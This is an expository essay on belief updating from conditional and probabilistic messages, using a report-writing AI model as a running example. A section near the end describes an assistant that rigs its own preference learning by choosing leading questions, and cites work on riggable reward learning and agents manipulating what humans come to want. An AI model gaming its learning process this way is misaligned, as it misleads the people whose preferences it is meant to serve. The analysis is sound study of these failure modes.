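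Eva and colleagues argue that this measure is the right one because it leads to the most accurate beliefs. They score a distribution by −ln of the probability it gives to the truth, so a lower score is better. The expected score of a new distribution Q under the assistant's prior P is −Σ P(h) ln Q(h). Among the distributions that meet the constraint, the one with the lowest expected score is also the one that minimises D(P‖Q). They add that no other f-divergence corresponds in this way to a strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, every agent expects its own current probabilities to score best.

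The argument is elegant, but it requires the assistant to evaluate its new beliefs using its old ones. Under the assistant's prior, a thorough report is no more likely to have tables than not, and the colleague has just corrected that probability. If the assistant trusts the colleague, it is unclear why it should calculate expected accuracy with odds it is about to abandon.

A conditional learned with certainty also needs separate treatment. D(P‖Q) is infinite for any Q that rules out a hypothesis with positive prior probability, so we can't choose an answer by comparing its values. Eva and colleagues condition in that case, which gives brief a probability of 2/3, so they accept the jump that van Fraassen wanted to avoid. They regard the jump as natural because a conditional rules out some of the ways its antecedent could be true only when it is certain.

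### When the condition's probability should move

A rule that always holds the antecedent's probability fixed can't be right, as Douven and Romeijn acknowledge. In one of their cases, a jeweller has been shot and a gold watch stolen, possibly by different people. Kate thinks Henry may be the thief but strongly doubts that he could shoot anyone. An inspector tells her, "If Henry robbed the jeweller, then he also shot him." Kate should become more confident that Henry wasn't the thief.

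To handle such cases, they attach a weight to each hypothesis in the Hellinger measure. A higher weight makes the agent more reluctant to change that hypothesis's probability. In one of their numerical examples, applied to the report, the assistant starts out 80% confident that the reader wants a thorough version and 20% confident that she wants tables, and then hears the 3 to 1 message.

| | Thorough, tables | Thorough, no tables | Brief, tables | Brief, no tables |
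|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the message | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Equal weights | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Weight of 100 on both hypotheses with tables | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.76 |

With equal weights, the assistant mostly gives up its doubts about tables and still expects a thorough report. With heavy weights on tables, it keeps those doubts and concludes that she probably wants a brief report without tables. The report it writes therefore depends on the weights. Douven and Romeijn don't say how to set them, and suggest that choosing an update rule may be an art.

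Eva and colleagues prefer to keep one rule and vary the constraints. They describe a scientist, Lena, who learns that a hypothesis makes some experimental result much more probable than she had thought. The hypothesis should become more probable if she already expects that result and less probable if she expects the opposite. If she has no view, its probability should stay the same. They propose adding a constraint that the antecedent's probability rises, falls or stays fixed, depending on whether the consequent's prior probability is above, below or equal to 1/2, and then minimising inverse relative entropy. They also offer a version in which the antecedent's probability stays fixed for a range of the consequent's prior probabilities around 1/2.

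In the original report example, the assistant gives tables a probability of exactly 1/2, so the probability of a brief report stays at 1/2. If the assistant had earlier evidence that the reader likes tables, the message would make a thorough report more probable. That direction seems right, but the proposal doesn't specify the size of the change. Inverse relative entropy is lowest when the antecedent's probability doesn't change, so an instruction to raise that probability by any amount has no best solution. For every increase, a smaller one also satisfies the instruction and has lower inverse relative entropy.

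### Turning the conditional into an event

In *Learning 'If'*, McNamara (2024) tries to recover the intuitive answer without a new rule or a distance measure. The method enlarges the space so that "if she wants the thorough version, she wants tables" is an event, then applies Jeffrey's rule to that event. This construction builds on van Fraassen's earlier work on the meaning of conditionals.

Each point in the larger space is an ordering of the four hypotheses. The first hypothesis is what the reader actually wants. A conditional is true in an ordering if the first hypothesis that satisfies the "if" part also satisfies the "then" part. Even when an ordering begins with a brief report, the first thorough hypothesis in it determines whether the conditional about thorough reports is true. The probability of an ordering is the probability of drawing the hypotheses in that order, without replacement,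 from an urn in which each has its prior probability.

With four equally probable hypotheses there are 24 orderings, each with probability 1/24:

| Ordering begins with | Conditional true | Conditional false |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough, tables | 6 | 0 |
| Thorough, no tables | 0 | 6 |
| Either brief report | 6 | 6 |

The conditional starts with probability 12/24, which equals the prior probability of tables given thorough. The message raises it to 3/4. Jeffrey's rule then gives probability 1/16 to each ordering in which the conditional is true and 1/48 to each in which it is false. The probability of thorough with tables becomes 6/16, or 3/8, and that of thorough without tables becomes 6/48, or 1/8. The probability of brief is 6/16 + 6/48, which is still 1/2. McNamara proves that this update agrees with Adams conditioning for every pair of factual propositions.

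The same table shows where the first principle goes wrong on this account. If the assistant becomes certain of the conditional, it deletes the six orderings that begin with a thorough report without tables and six of the twelve that begin with a brief report. That leaves six thorough orderings and six brief ones, so brief still has probability 1/2. Deleting only the hypothesis "thorough, no tables" would have kept all twelve brief orderings and raised that probability to 2/3.

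An assistant can adopt this method only if it thinks there is a fact about what the reader would want in a thorough report even when she wants a brief one. That seems reasonable for reports, since someone who wants two pages today may have settled views about tables in long documents. The urn also makes this fact independent of whether she wants a thorough report. Douven and Romeijn made the same independence judgement in words, and the calculation can't justify that judgement. In the case of Kate and the jeweller, where independence fails, the orderings would need different probabilities or Kate would have to condition on further evidence.

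### Arguments for a rise

One argument for raising the probability of Blue relies on counting instead of relative entropy. Suppose we divide the map into a very large number of equal squares, half of them Blue, and look at every set of squares in which Red Headquarters squares outnumber Red Second Company squares by 3 to 1. If all these sets are equally probable, Blue squares make up about 55% of a set on average. Most of these sets contain about half of the Blue squares but only about 41% of the Red squares. Sets with half of the Red squares are relatively rare because they have to include three quarters of the Headquarters squares and only a quarter of the Second Company squares.

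At certainty, the count gives 2/3, as van Fraassen's principle requires. It supports relative entropy on the direction of the change but not on the amount, since the count gives 0.55 and relative entropy gives 0.533. But nothing in the story suggests that the officer's information picks out a set of squares, with all sets equally likely.

The conditional limit theorem describes a situation in which 0.533 is right. Suppose the colleague has a large file of past requests, each equally likely to have been any of the four kinds, independently of the others. The colleague reports that among the thorough requests in the file, those with tables outnumber those without by 3 to 1. A split this uneven is more likely if the file contains fewer thorough requests, so conditioning on the report makes such files more probable. As the file grows, the chance that a request drawn from it was brief approaches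 0.533. A message about what one reader wants gives the assistant no such file to reason about.

Vasudevan (2020), in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, looks for a justification in how Judy regards the officer. On this account, she is showing the officer "epistemic charity" by assuming that the report leaves out nothing relevant, rather than trying to be as uncertain as possible. That would explain why minimizing relative entropy is sometimes appropriate when the informant is careful. But the assistant may have good reason to reject the assumption, since colleagues often answer only the question they were asked. Judy may too, because the radio failed before the officer could add anything.

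In *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin*, McCutcheon (2019) compared the example behind this interpretation with a new one that favours inverse relative entropy, and concluded that relative entropy depends on hidden assumptions other than the one Vasudevan proposed. If each measure has examples that suit it, the assistant can't choose a measure by the form of the message.

### How much the officer might know

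In the earlier paper, McCutcheon analyzed Judy's problem by considering what the officer could have learned. Judy treats the officer as an expert, so her probability for Blue should be the average of the probabilities the officer might have, given the message. That average depends on whether the officer would have told her if the evidence had ruled out Blue. If so, the officer's "I don't know" is evidence for Blue, because it excludes the possibility that the officer is certain Judy is in Red territory.

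There is also an effect in the other direction, which McCutcheon calls regression to the mean. Suppose two equally skilled players are in a poker final, one with 98% of the chips and the other with 2%. You leave for a few minutes and, when you return, learn only that neither player is out. The player with fewer chips was more likely to be eliminated, so survival is better news for that player, whose chance of winning is now above 2%. Similarly, evidence is generally more likely to eliminate a small region than a large one when neither contains Judy. If she learns that the officer has ruled out Red Second Company but neither of the other two regions, the probabilities of Blue and Red Headquarters should end up closer together than the 2 to 1 ratio that conditioning would leave, with Blue between 1/2 and 2/3.

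McCutcheon simulated this with a four-player game. Each player stands for one of the four areas and starts with $250, and the players' shares of the money represent the officer's changing probabilities. They play random hands for small stakes, and playing more hands represents the officer seeing more evidence. The simulation averages the Blue players' share at moments when the Red Headquarters player holds a given proportion of the Red money.

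| Longest period of evidence | Blue, 3 to 1 | Blue, certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 75,000 hands | 0.527 | 0.664 |
| 250,000 hands | 0.492 | 0.653 |

When the officer has less evidence available, the answer at 3 to 1 is close to the one relative entropy gives. When the officer has more, the probability of Blue falls slightly below the intuitive 1/2. McCutcheon doesn't regard either answer as correct, because the story doesn't say how much the officer is likely to know. The game is only a rough model of evidence, but it shows that the probability of Blue can rise or fall depending only on how much the informant is expected to know.

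### Leaving the answer open

Perhaps the assistant shouldn't settle on a single answer when the message doesn't determine one. Huisman (2014), in *On Indeterminate Updating of Credences*, argues that the rational response to messages like Judy's is generally a family of distributions, and extends this to every case in which people would otherwise minimise relative entropy. On this view, the assistant would keep the 3 to 1 odds within thorough and assign brief a range of probabilities.

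A range of probabilities is useful because the assistant can go ahead when the preferred draft is the same throughout the range, and has a reason to ask a question when it isn't. The drawback depends on how wide the range is. If it includes every distribution with the right odds, the probability of brief could be anything from 0 to 1, and the assistant loses its prior of 1/2. Restricting the range to values near 1/2 would avoid this, but requires some view about what the colleague might have known. Eva and colleagues set the proposal aside because they want a rule that gives exact probabilities.

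### What the colleague saw

Three colleagues could each send the 3 to 1 message for a different reason. Suppose each began with equal probabilities for the four reports, saw one piece of evidence, and conditioned on it. The third column gives the relative probability of the evidence under each report, in this order: thorough with tables, thorough without tables, brief with tables, brief without tables.

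| What the colleague saw | Odds for tables, if thorough | Relative probability of the evidence | Brief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| She praised a long report with tables | 3 to 1 | 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.333 |
| She chose a sample page with a table | 3 to 1 | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 0.500 |
| She turned down a long report without tables | 3 to 1 | 3, 1, 3, 3 | 0.600 |

All three messages would be accurate. An assistant that knew their origin should start on a thorough draft in the first case and a brief one in the third. In the second, it would have no reason to prefer either.

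When the origin is unknown, the assistant has to guess how probable the message would be if the reader wanted a brief report. Let b be that probability, averaged over the two brief hypotheses and scaled so that the corresponding values are 3 for thorough with tables and 1 for thorough without. The posterior probability of brief is then b/(b + 2). Douven and Romeijn's answer corresponds to b = 2, halfway between 1 and 3, while relative entropy corresponds to b ≈ 2.28 and the chi-squared measure to b = 2.5. Each method in effect sets b without using any information about the colleague.

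The dispute about certainty has the same source. If the colleague would never send "certainly tables" for a reader who wants a thorough report without tables, the probability that the reader wants a brief report depends on how often the colleague would send that message for a reader who wants a brief one. The probability is 2/3 if the colleague would send it as often as for a reader who wants a thorough report with tables, and 1/2 if the colleague would send it half as often.

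## When the AI can predict the direction of its own update

After the 3 to 1 message, minimising relative entropy lowered the probability of a thorough report from 0.5 to 0.467, and any other change in the odds would have lowered it too. Seidenfeld proved in *Entropy and Uncertainty* that, whatever the prior, an agent that minimises relative entropy after learning a new conditional probability given some uncertain event will lower the probability of that event.

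The assistant can therefore predict which way its belief will move before the colleague has written a word.

### Deceptive updating

Gaifman and Vasudevan (2011), in *Deceptive updating and minimal information methods*, call an update rule deceptive for a given prior and family of possible constraints if there is an event whose probability falls whenever a constraint changes the agent's probabilities. Here the event is "thorough", and the family contains every value the colleague might give for the probability of tables in a thorough report. We could equally track "brief", whose probability rises each time.

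Friedman and Shimony's objection to maximum entropy required a higher-order probability, meaning a probability for each value the colleague might report, and Jaynes refused to grant one. The charge of deceptiveness requires only that the agent see that its rule is deceptive and admit that the message might change its mind. Every deceptive rule also lacks higher-order support, because updated probabilities that are sometimes below the prior and never above it can't average to the prior. But a rule can lack higher-order support without being deceptive, so Gaifman and Vasudevan regard deceptiveness as the worse fault.

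Their proof covers relative entropy and any other measure that penalizes a change in the split within "thorough" more heavily as "thorough" becomes more probable, given some conditions on how the penalties combine. One of their examples is the chi-squared measure. The Hellinger measure has the same fault, since it multiplies the odds of a thorough report by 0.933 after the 3 to 1 message.

Inverse relative entropy avoids this problem as long as the odds fall short of certainty. But when the odds become certain, Eva and colleagues use conditioning, which lowers the probability of "thorough". If the assistant gives any positive probability to receiving such a message, its probability for "thorough" can again fall but not rise.

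### The number on a slip of paper

Gaifman and Vasudevan describe an agent, Ann, who uses a deceptive rule. Someone has already written the reported value on a slip of paper, and she only has to look. Ann knows the number will either lower her probability for some event or leave it unchanged. Would she pay to see it?

If Ann would pay even a tiny amount to learn the number, she must think it could change her beliefs. Since it can only lower this one, her present probability is already too high. If she would pay nothing, she must be certain that the number won't change her beliefs, and calling her plan "updating" is misleading. Payment is a rough test, since people also turn down information that would change their beliefs but not their decisions. The argument doesn't depend on it, though, because Ann still either takes the possibility of a change seriously or doesn't.

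The same incoherence can cost Ann money. Suppose she has the assistant's prior and bets 1 dollar on "thorough" at even odds. The slip shows 3 to 1, so her probability for "thorough" falls to 0.467. She now considers it fair to bet 1 dollar against "thorough" for a possible gain of 0.467/0.533, or 0.877 dollars.

| | Reader wants thorough | Reader wants brief |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on thorough, before the slip | +1.00 | −1.00 |
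| Bet against thorough, after the slip | −1.00 | +0.88 |
| Total | 0 | −0.12 |

More lopsided odds cost her more. At 7 to 1 she would lose 27 cents if the reader wants a brief report, and the loss approaches 50 cents as the odds approach certainty. She might not lose money, but she can't make a profit whatever number is on the slip, and she could have worked that out before placing the first bet. The same bets work against an agent with a range of priors, provided it uses the same prior from the range to price both bets.

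Some philosophers reject arguments of this kind because the bets happen at different times. In their view, rationality requires a person's beliefs to fit together at any one moment, so someone who changes her mind between bets may lose money without being irrational. Gaifman and Vasudevan attribute the worry to the chance that she learned other relevant information between the bets. They suggest treating the rule as a default, so Ann may decline the second bet if she can point to something relevant she learned besides the number, but not merely because time has passed.

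They also give a version in which she places every bet before looking. It uses bets that are off, with the stakes returned, unless some condition holds. Suppose the slip must say even odds, 3 to 1 for tables, or 3 to 1 against. Ann accepts three bets:

- 1 dollar on "thorough" at even odds.
- 1 dollar against "thorough" at even odds, off unless the slip says even odds.
- 1 dollar against "thorough" at 0.877 to 1, off unless the slip says 3 to 1 in either direction.

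If the slip shows even odds, the two bets still in force cancel out. Otherwise she breaks even or loses 12 cents, as before. When the slip can show any number, her new probability can be arbitrarily close to 1/2, and it takes infinitely many bets to expose her to a possible loss after every informative number. Gaifman and Vasudevan then assume that an agent who would accept any finite number of these bets would accept them all.

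This version also assumes that an agent who plans to hold a probability of 0.467 after a message should already accept a bet at those odds conditional on the message. A defender of relative entropy could deny this, but the assistant would then have one opinion today about what a 3 to 1 message would show and a plan to adopt a different one when the message arrived.

### Apples and pears

The betting argument applies only when there is a prior that the new probabilities can conflict with. Someone who uses maximum entropy to choose a first distribution doesn't have a prior yet, and Gaifman and Vasudevan treat this case separately. A bag holds many apples and pears, and some of each are expensive and some are cheap. Abe has no probabilities for the next fruit drawn. He is about to learn what share of the apples are expensive, and will then adopt the maximum entropy distribution over the four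 combinations of fruit and price.

Abe can work out that his probability for an apple will be below 1/2, or exactly 1/2 if half the apples are expensive. So he prefers a bet on a pear to a bet on an apple before he has learned anything about the bag. He knows only that someone will soon tell him a ratio, which is hardly evidence that apples are scarce. He has this preference because minimising information makes the news matter as little as possible, and a fact about apples matters less when there are fewer of them.

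The problem is worse if Abe can choose what to learn. Suppose three quarters of the apples and three quarters of the pears are expensive. His probability for an apple becomes 0.467 if he asks about the apples and 0.533 if he asks about the pears. Gaifman and Vasudevan call a rule shifty when one family of constraints can only lower an event's probability and another family of the same type can only raise it. They doubt that 0.467 can represent Abe's belief about apples when he knows that asking the other question would have given him a probability of at least 1/2.

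Paris defended maximum entropy on the condition that the constraints express everything the agent knows. Abe arguably breaks this condition, because he ignores how his informant learned the ratio. The informant may have counted the apples because there were few of them, for example. Gaifman and Vasudevan reply that no agent can write down all such background, and that this sort of speculation would never end if it were part of the problem.

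### When a reported average is deceptive

When the evidence constrains an average, whether minimising relative entropy is deceptive depends on the values of the outcomes. Gaifman and Vasudevan start from a uniform prior and define a mean event as a proper subset of the outcomes with the same unweighted average as the full set. If there is no mean event, the method is not deceptive. If a mean event includes every outcome between its lowest and highest values, its probability can only fall.

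The neutral score on the three-point scale is a mean event of this sort. So are faces 3 and 4 of an ordinary die, and the two-page and three-page reports among the four possible ones. When the colleague said to expect three pages on average, the combined probability of those two reports fell from 0.5 to 0.46, and "expect two pages" would have had the same effect. The smallest update that shifts an average moves probability to outcomes far from the centre, because those outcomes affect the average more.

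As an example with no mean event, Gaifman and Vasudevan offer a die numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7. The example is mistaken, because faces 2, 4 and 5 average 11/3, the same as the whole die. If each extra spot multiplies a face's probability by x, the combined weight of 1, 3 and 7 exceeds that of 2, 4 and 5 by

x(x − 1)²(x⁴ + 2x³ + 2x² + x + 1).

This is positive unless x = 1, so the chance of rolling a 2, 4 or 5 can only fall, and the rule is deceptive after all. Changing the 7 to an 8 fixes the example, because the faces then add up to 23, and a mean event with k faces would have to add up to 23k/6, which isn't a whole number for any k below 6.

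The rule is not deceptive on the repaired die, though Shimony's theorem shows that it still lacks higher-order support. It only barely avoids being deceptive, so an agent with this die is not much better off. Face 4 lies just above the average, and the right report can raise its probability from 0.1667 to 0.1671 at most, while a reported average of 6 would cut it to 0.118.

### How Jaynes escapes

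Gaifman and Vasudevan think Jaynes avoids these troubles if he is judged by how he applied the rule rather than by the more sweeping claims made for it. On their reading, the agent uses maximum entropy only to choose a starting distribution, not to update one, and only when the constraints include every physical influence on the experiment. The agent then conditions on events. If the results show that an influence was missing, the agent discards the distribution and chooses a new one under different constraints. The new distribution doesn't have to agree with the old one, so the two can't conflict.

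Physics also settles which average to use. Suppose we relabel faces 1 to 6 of a die as 4, 5, 6, 1, 2 and 3. A report of the average number of spots can only lower the probability of rolling 2, 3, 4 or 5, while a report of the average label can only raise it. Jaynes had a reason to prefer the spots, which is that carving them removes ivory. Faces with more spots lose more ivory, which shifts the centre of gravity away from them. So 4 should come up slightly more often than 3, and the gap should be three times as large between 5 and 2 and five times as large between 6 and 1. Further assumptions about how people make dice led Jaynes to expect the probabilities to curve upwards as well. Someone who accepts all this already has grounds to give faces 2 to 5 a combined probability of no more than 2/3.

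An assistant guessing what a reader wants will rarely have anything comparable, because the colleague may have happened to mention tables in long reports and not in short ones.

### An assistant that picks its own questions

Sometimes the assistant decides what the colleague will mention. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes agents that assign probabilities to possible profiles of a user's preferences, then look for the one clarifying question that would best reveal those preferences. In a user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot's learning system revised its posterior after every answer and used it to choose the next comparison.

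Suppose the report assistant works this way, but updates on each answer by minimising relative entropy. It asks the colleague, "If she wants the thorough version, how likely is she to want tables?" It then asks the same about nine other features, such as charts, footnotes and an appendix. It begins at 50% for each feature and treats them as independent. Each answer of 3 to 1, whether for or against the feature, multiplies the odds that she wants the thorough version by 0.877. It could instead raise those odds by asking all ten questions about the brief version.

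Suppose the assistant scores 10 for a brief report if the reader wants one, 6 for a thorough report if she wants one, and 0 for the wrong kind. Thorough reports score lower because they are harder to write well.

| Questions asked | Probability of thorough afterwards | Report it would write | Score it then expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Brief | 5.0 |
| Ten about the thorough version | 0.21 | Brief | 7.9 |
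| Ten about the brief version | 0.79 | Thorough | 4.7 |

An assistant that plans to maximize its own later estimate of its score will ask only about thorough reports. It doesn't need to know the answers in advance, as long as it expects them not to split evenly. This doesn't improve its real prospects, because if half of such readers want a brief report, writing brief reports still scores 5 on average.

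Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call a learning process of this kind riggable. A process is unriggable if, at every stage, the agent's plans for what to do next don't change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had already warned that an agent that follows its current values while learning new ones has a motive to manipulate the learning.

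Conditioning prevents rigging if the assistant treats the reader's wishes as already settled and each answer as evidence about them. By the law of total probability, its expected posterior for "thorough" then equals its prior of 0.5, whatever it asks. It may still ask leading questions, but it will discount the answers by the right amount if its model of how people answer is correct.

### Choosing whom to ask

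An AI can rig its learning without an entropy rule. In the main example from Armstrong and colleagues, a child chooses between banking and medicine by asking a parent, and treats the first answer as final. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can secure the higher reward by asking the mother. An assistant could rig its learning in the same way if it treated the first colleague it consulted as the final authority on the reader.

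Armstrong and colleagues simulated this in a small gridworld with money on one side of the agent, a stethoscope on the other and a penalty of 0.1 per move. An agent that knew the mother would say "banker" still went to ask her before collecting the money. It received a reward of 9.5, compared with 9.9 for going straight to the money. An agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" asked neither, remained formally undecided and took the money. Its expected reward was 4.9 by its own calculation, but −0.1 by the reward function both parents would have confirmed.

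An unriggable process can still be manipulated. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. With or without the swap, the goal is equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, because losing at chess is much easier than winning.

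Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the agent's probabilities for the reward functions come entirely from its beliefs about facts that its actions can't alter. Designers can make any learning process meet this condition by having the agent pursue the reward it would have learned under some fixed default policy. For the assistant, the default policy could be to give the reader a standard questionnaire. The assistant could still ask other questions, but only to find out how the reader would have answered the questionnaire. However, people must get the default right in advance. Armstrong and colleagues think that a process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

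### Wishes that change and beliefs that drift

Later work questions whether there is a settled fact about what humans want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models people whose reward functions change over time, partly because of what the AI does. It compares eight natural definitions of alignment and finds that each either may permit undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical.

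This problem already arises in ordinary shopping. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should elicit people's preferences and also help people construct them. In one conversation it recounts, GPT-5.2 asked 20 questions of a user who wanted a dress, and the user could answer only some of them. The model's detailed descriptions of particular items then led the user to form more preferences. An agent that chooses which dresses to describe influences what the user comes to want, and conditioning on the user's answers won't remove that influence.

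He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models' updates are predictable. They measured how confident the models sounded at the start and end of their reasoning, then fitted a line that uses the starting confidence to predict the change. The slope should be zero for a Bayesian. If a model tends to go from 0.8 to 0.9 and from 0.2 to 0.1, the slope is about 0.33. Across forecasting questions, value-laden debates and reviews of academic papers, they found that models such as GPT-4o commonly moved further towards what they already believed, and steeper slopes went with less accurate forecasts. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. Among models that have had only pre-training, the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes's theorem when given evidence.

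The report assistant's fault would barely affect that slope. After a 3 to 1 answer about the thorough version, the probability of "thorough" falls by 0.011 from a starting value of 0.1, by 0.033 from 0.5 and by 0.012 from 0.9, so the size of the drop doesn't grow or shrink steadily with the starting value. To catch the fault, a tester would also have to compare the average change on questions about thorough reports with the average change on questions about brief ones.

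## Asking why the message was sent: the three prisoners and the headquarters radio

Conditioning on the wrong event can also produce an update whose direction the agent could have predicted. The usual example is the three-prisoners puzzle, which Grünwald and Halpern work through. A jailer is going to execute two of three prisoners, a, b and c. Prisoner a doesn't know which two, so he gives himself a 2/3 chance of execution. He asks the jailer, who knows, to name one prisoner other than himself who will die. At least one of b and c must die, so a expects to learn nothing about his own chances.

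The jailer names b. If a conditions on "b will die", then a and c are equally likely to survive, and a's chance of execution falls from 2/3 to 1/2. But it would also have fallen to 1/2 if the jailer had named c, so a could have lowered his estimate to 1/2 without asking.

He mistakenly conditions on b's death rather than on the jailer naming b. If c survives, the jailer has to name b. If a survives, the jailer can name b or c. Let s be the probability that he names b in that case.

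| Survivor | Jailer names b | Jailer names c |
|---|---|---|
| a | s/3 | (1 − s)/3 |
| b | 0 | 1/3 |
| c | 1/3 | 0 |

After hearing "b", a should keep only the middle column and rescale it, which makes his chance of survival s/(1 + s). If the jailer picks at random when he has a choice, s is 1/2 and a's chance of execution is still 2/3. If the jailer names b whenever he can, a's chance of execution falls to 1/2, but hearing "c" would have meant that a was certain to be executed.

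### The enlarged space

Each cell of that table combines what is true with the message the speaker sent, and together the cells form an enlarged space of possibilities. An agent that has a prior and knows the speaker's protocol can use Bayes's theorem to update on having received the message.

The assistant can face the same puzzle. Suppose it already knows that the reader doesn't want a brief report without tables, and it gives the other three hypotheses a probability of 1/3 each. The colleague will write either "she wants the thorough version" or "she wants tables", whichever is true, and will pick at random if both are. The assistant receives "she wants the thorough version". If it conditions only on the truth of that message, the probability that she wants tables is 1/2. But if she wanted both, the colleague would have mentioned tables instead half the time. Conditioning on having received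 the message therefore gives 1/3 to thorough with tables and 2/3 to thorough without, so the assistant should leave the tables out.

### Coarsening at random

Conditioning on the words alone is sometimes enough. Suppose the colleague only sends true messages, and let U be the set of hypotheses under which a message is true. The words are enough if

P(message | h) = P(message | h′) for all h and h′ in U with positive prior probability.

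The common factor then cancels in Bayes's theorem and leaves P(h)/P(U), the ordinary result of conditioning on U. Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random. The message is a coarser description of the truth, and the details it omits don't affect the speaker's choice of description.

Grünwald and Halpern show that this rarely holds when there are two possible messages and both can be true at once. If only "thorough" is true, the colleague must send "thorough", so that message has probability 1. The condition then requires it to have probability 1 under every hypothesis that makes it true, including thorough with tables. By the same reasoning, "tables" must also have probability 1 under thorough with tables. The two messages can't both have probability 1, so the condition can hold for both only if the probability that both are true is 0 or 1.

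It always holds when no two possible messages can be true together. It also holds when someone picks a question without regard to the answer and the speaker answers truthfully. This gives an assistant a reason to ask its own questions. If it asks "thorough or brief?" and the colleague replies "thorough", it can condition on that answer and keep tables at 1/2. If the colleague had volunteered "thorough", the word would have counted against tables.

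An assistant can't check the condition by counting messages alone. Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that any set of message frequencies is compatible with coarsening at random. They add that this sometimes requires assigning zero probability to possibilities the agent had taken seriously. To test the condition properly, the assistant would need to find out what some readers wanted and compare that with what the colleague had written.

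Ratings of AI systems raise the same problem. If 80% of users are satisfied, but only 2% of them leave a rating, compared with 10% of dissatisfied users, only 44% of the ratings will be positive. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) groups conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all conversations. It assumes that, within a topic, whether a user leaves feedback doesn't depend on the quality of the answer. This works if difficult topics attract more ratings, but not if dissatisfied users are more likely to leave ratings within every topic.

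Silence is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that people often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from open conversation, even when they are satisfied. A system that treats every uncopied answer as a failure would therefore underrate its conversational answers.

### Messages that give probabilities

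Jeffrey's rule has a similar matching condition. Suppose the colleague writes "70% thorough, 30% brief", and those figures are correct given that the colleague wrote them. Grünwald and Halpern prove that Jeffrey's rule gives the same answer as conditioning in the enlarged space exactly when the message is equally probable under every hypothesis within a cell. The message can be more probable for thorough reports than for brief ones, but within each group it must be equally probable with or without tables. For messages about a single partition, some protocol always meets this condition, whatever the probabilities of the messages.

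Minimum relative entropy does worse. "Thorough" and "tables" are overlapping events that divide the possibilities into the four original hypotheses, each with a prior of 1/4. Suppose the colleague can send only two messages, which are equally likely: "70% thorough, 70% tables" and "30% thorough, 30% tables". Relative entropy treats the two features as independent, with these results:

| | Thorough, tables | Thorough, no tables | Brief, tables | Brief, no tables |
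|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "70% and 70%" | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| After "30% and 30%" | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

If these results came from conditioning, they would average to the prior of 0.25 in every column. The rule could still be right about one message. But if conditioning gives "thorough with tables" a probability of 0.49 after the higher figures, it must give 0.01 after the lower ones, and relative entropy gives 0.09.

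With this uniform prior, the general reason is short. Let the first message have probability λ. Let the two messages put the probability of "thorough" at α₁ and α₂ and that of "tables" at β₁ and β₂. The average for thorough with tables then differs from 1/4 by

λ(1 − λ)(α₁ − α₂)(β₁ − β₂).

This is zero only if both messages give the same probability to one of the features, and that probability must then be the feature's prior, 1/2. Such messages change only the other feature, so Jeffrey's rule could have handled them. Grünwald and Halpern prove this for any prior that gives every hypothesis some probability. If there are two possible messages about overlapping events, minimizing relative entropy can match conditioning for both only if Jeffrey's rule could have handled both. For reported conditional probabilities such as the 3 to 1 message, they credit Seidenfeld with showing that, under very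 weak conditions, no enlarged space makes the two methods agree.

If the colleague could also send "70% and 30%" and "30% and 70%", and all four messages were equally likely, the averages would all be 0.25 and relative entropy could match conditioning. Any other probabilities for the four messages would rule out a match. The conference version of Grünwald and Halpern's paper shows that such matches are isolated cases. The main exception is the average of a large sample, where the conditional limit theorem applies.

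### Headquarters reports its own belief

Judy Benjamin needs an enlarged probability space to condition on the 3 to 1 message, and the story doesn't supply one, so Grove and Halpern propose one. Van Fraassen had treated the radio message as an instruction about what Judy should believe. Grove and Halpern treat it as a true statement about what headquarters believes, since it was false of Judy's own beliefs when it arrived.

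Headquarters' belief consists of four probabilities, one for each area, that add up to 1. Judy starts by treating all such sets of four numbers as equally likely. She could generate one at random in three independent steps: choose how much probability goes to Blue, divide that amount between the two Blue areas, and divide the rest between the two Red areas. Judy learns from the officer's message only how headquarters divides Red, so it doesn't change what she thinks about the total for Blue.

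Let p be the probability that headquarters gives to Blue. Under Judy's prior, p has density 6p(1 − p), and the message leaves this density unchanged. Judy trusts headquarters, so her own probability for Blue is the average of the values that headquarters might hold:

∫ p × 6p(1 − p) dp = 1/2, with p running from 0 to 1.

The answer is 1/2 whatever odds the officer reports, which agrees with most people's intuition.

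Grove and Halpern list five assumptions behind this result:

1. The belief of headquarters is a probability distribution over the four areas.
2. Judy's prior is uniform over those distributions, described by the probabilities of three of the areas.
3. Headquarters can only send messages that give the probability of Red Headquarters within Red, and it sends the one that matches its belief.
4. A reported value means that the true value lies within some small margin of it.
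5. Judy's probability for each area is her expectation of the probability that headquarters gives it.

The small margin explains why the probability of Blue stays at 1/2 even when the officer reports a probability of 1, rather than jumping to van Fraassen's 2/3. On this reading, headquarters is almost sure, but not certain, that if Judy is in Red, she isn't in Red Second Company. The uniform prior is more questionable, and Grove and Halpern acknowledge that describing the same beliefs with different quantities would give a different prior.

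### A colleague who chooses what to mention

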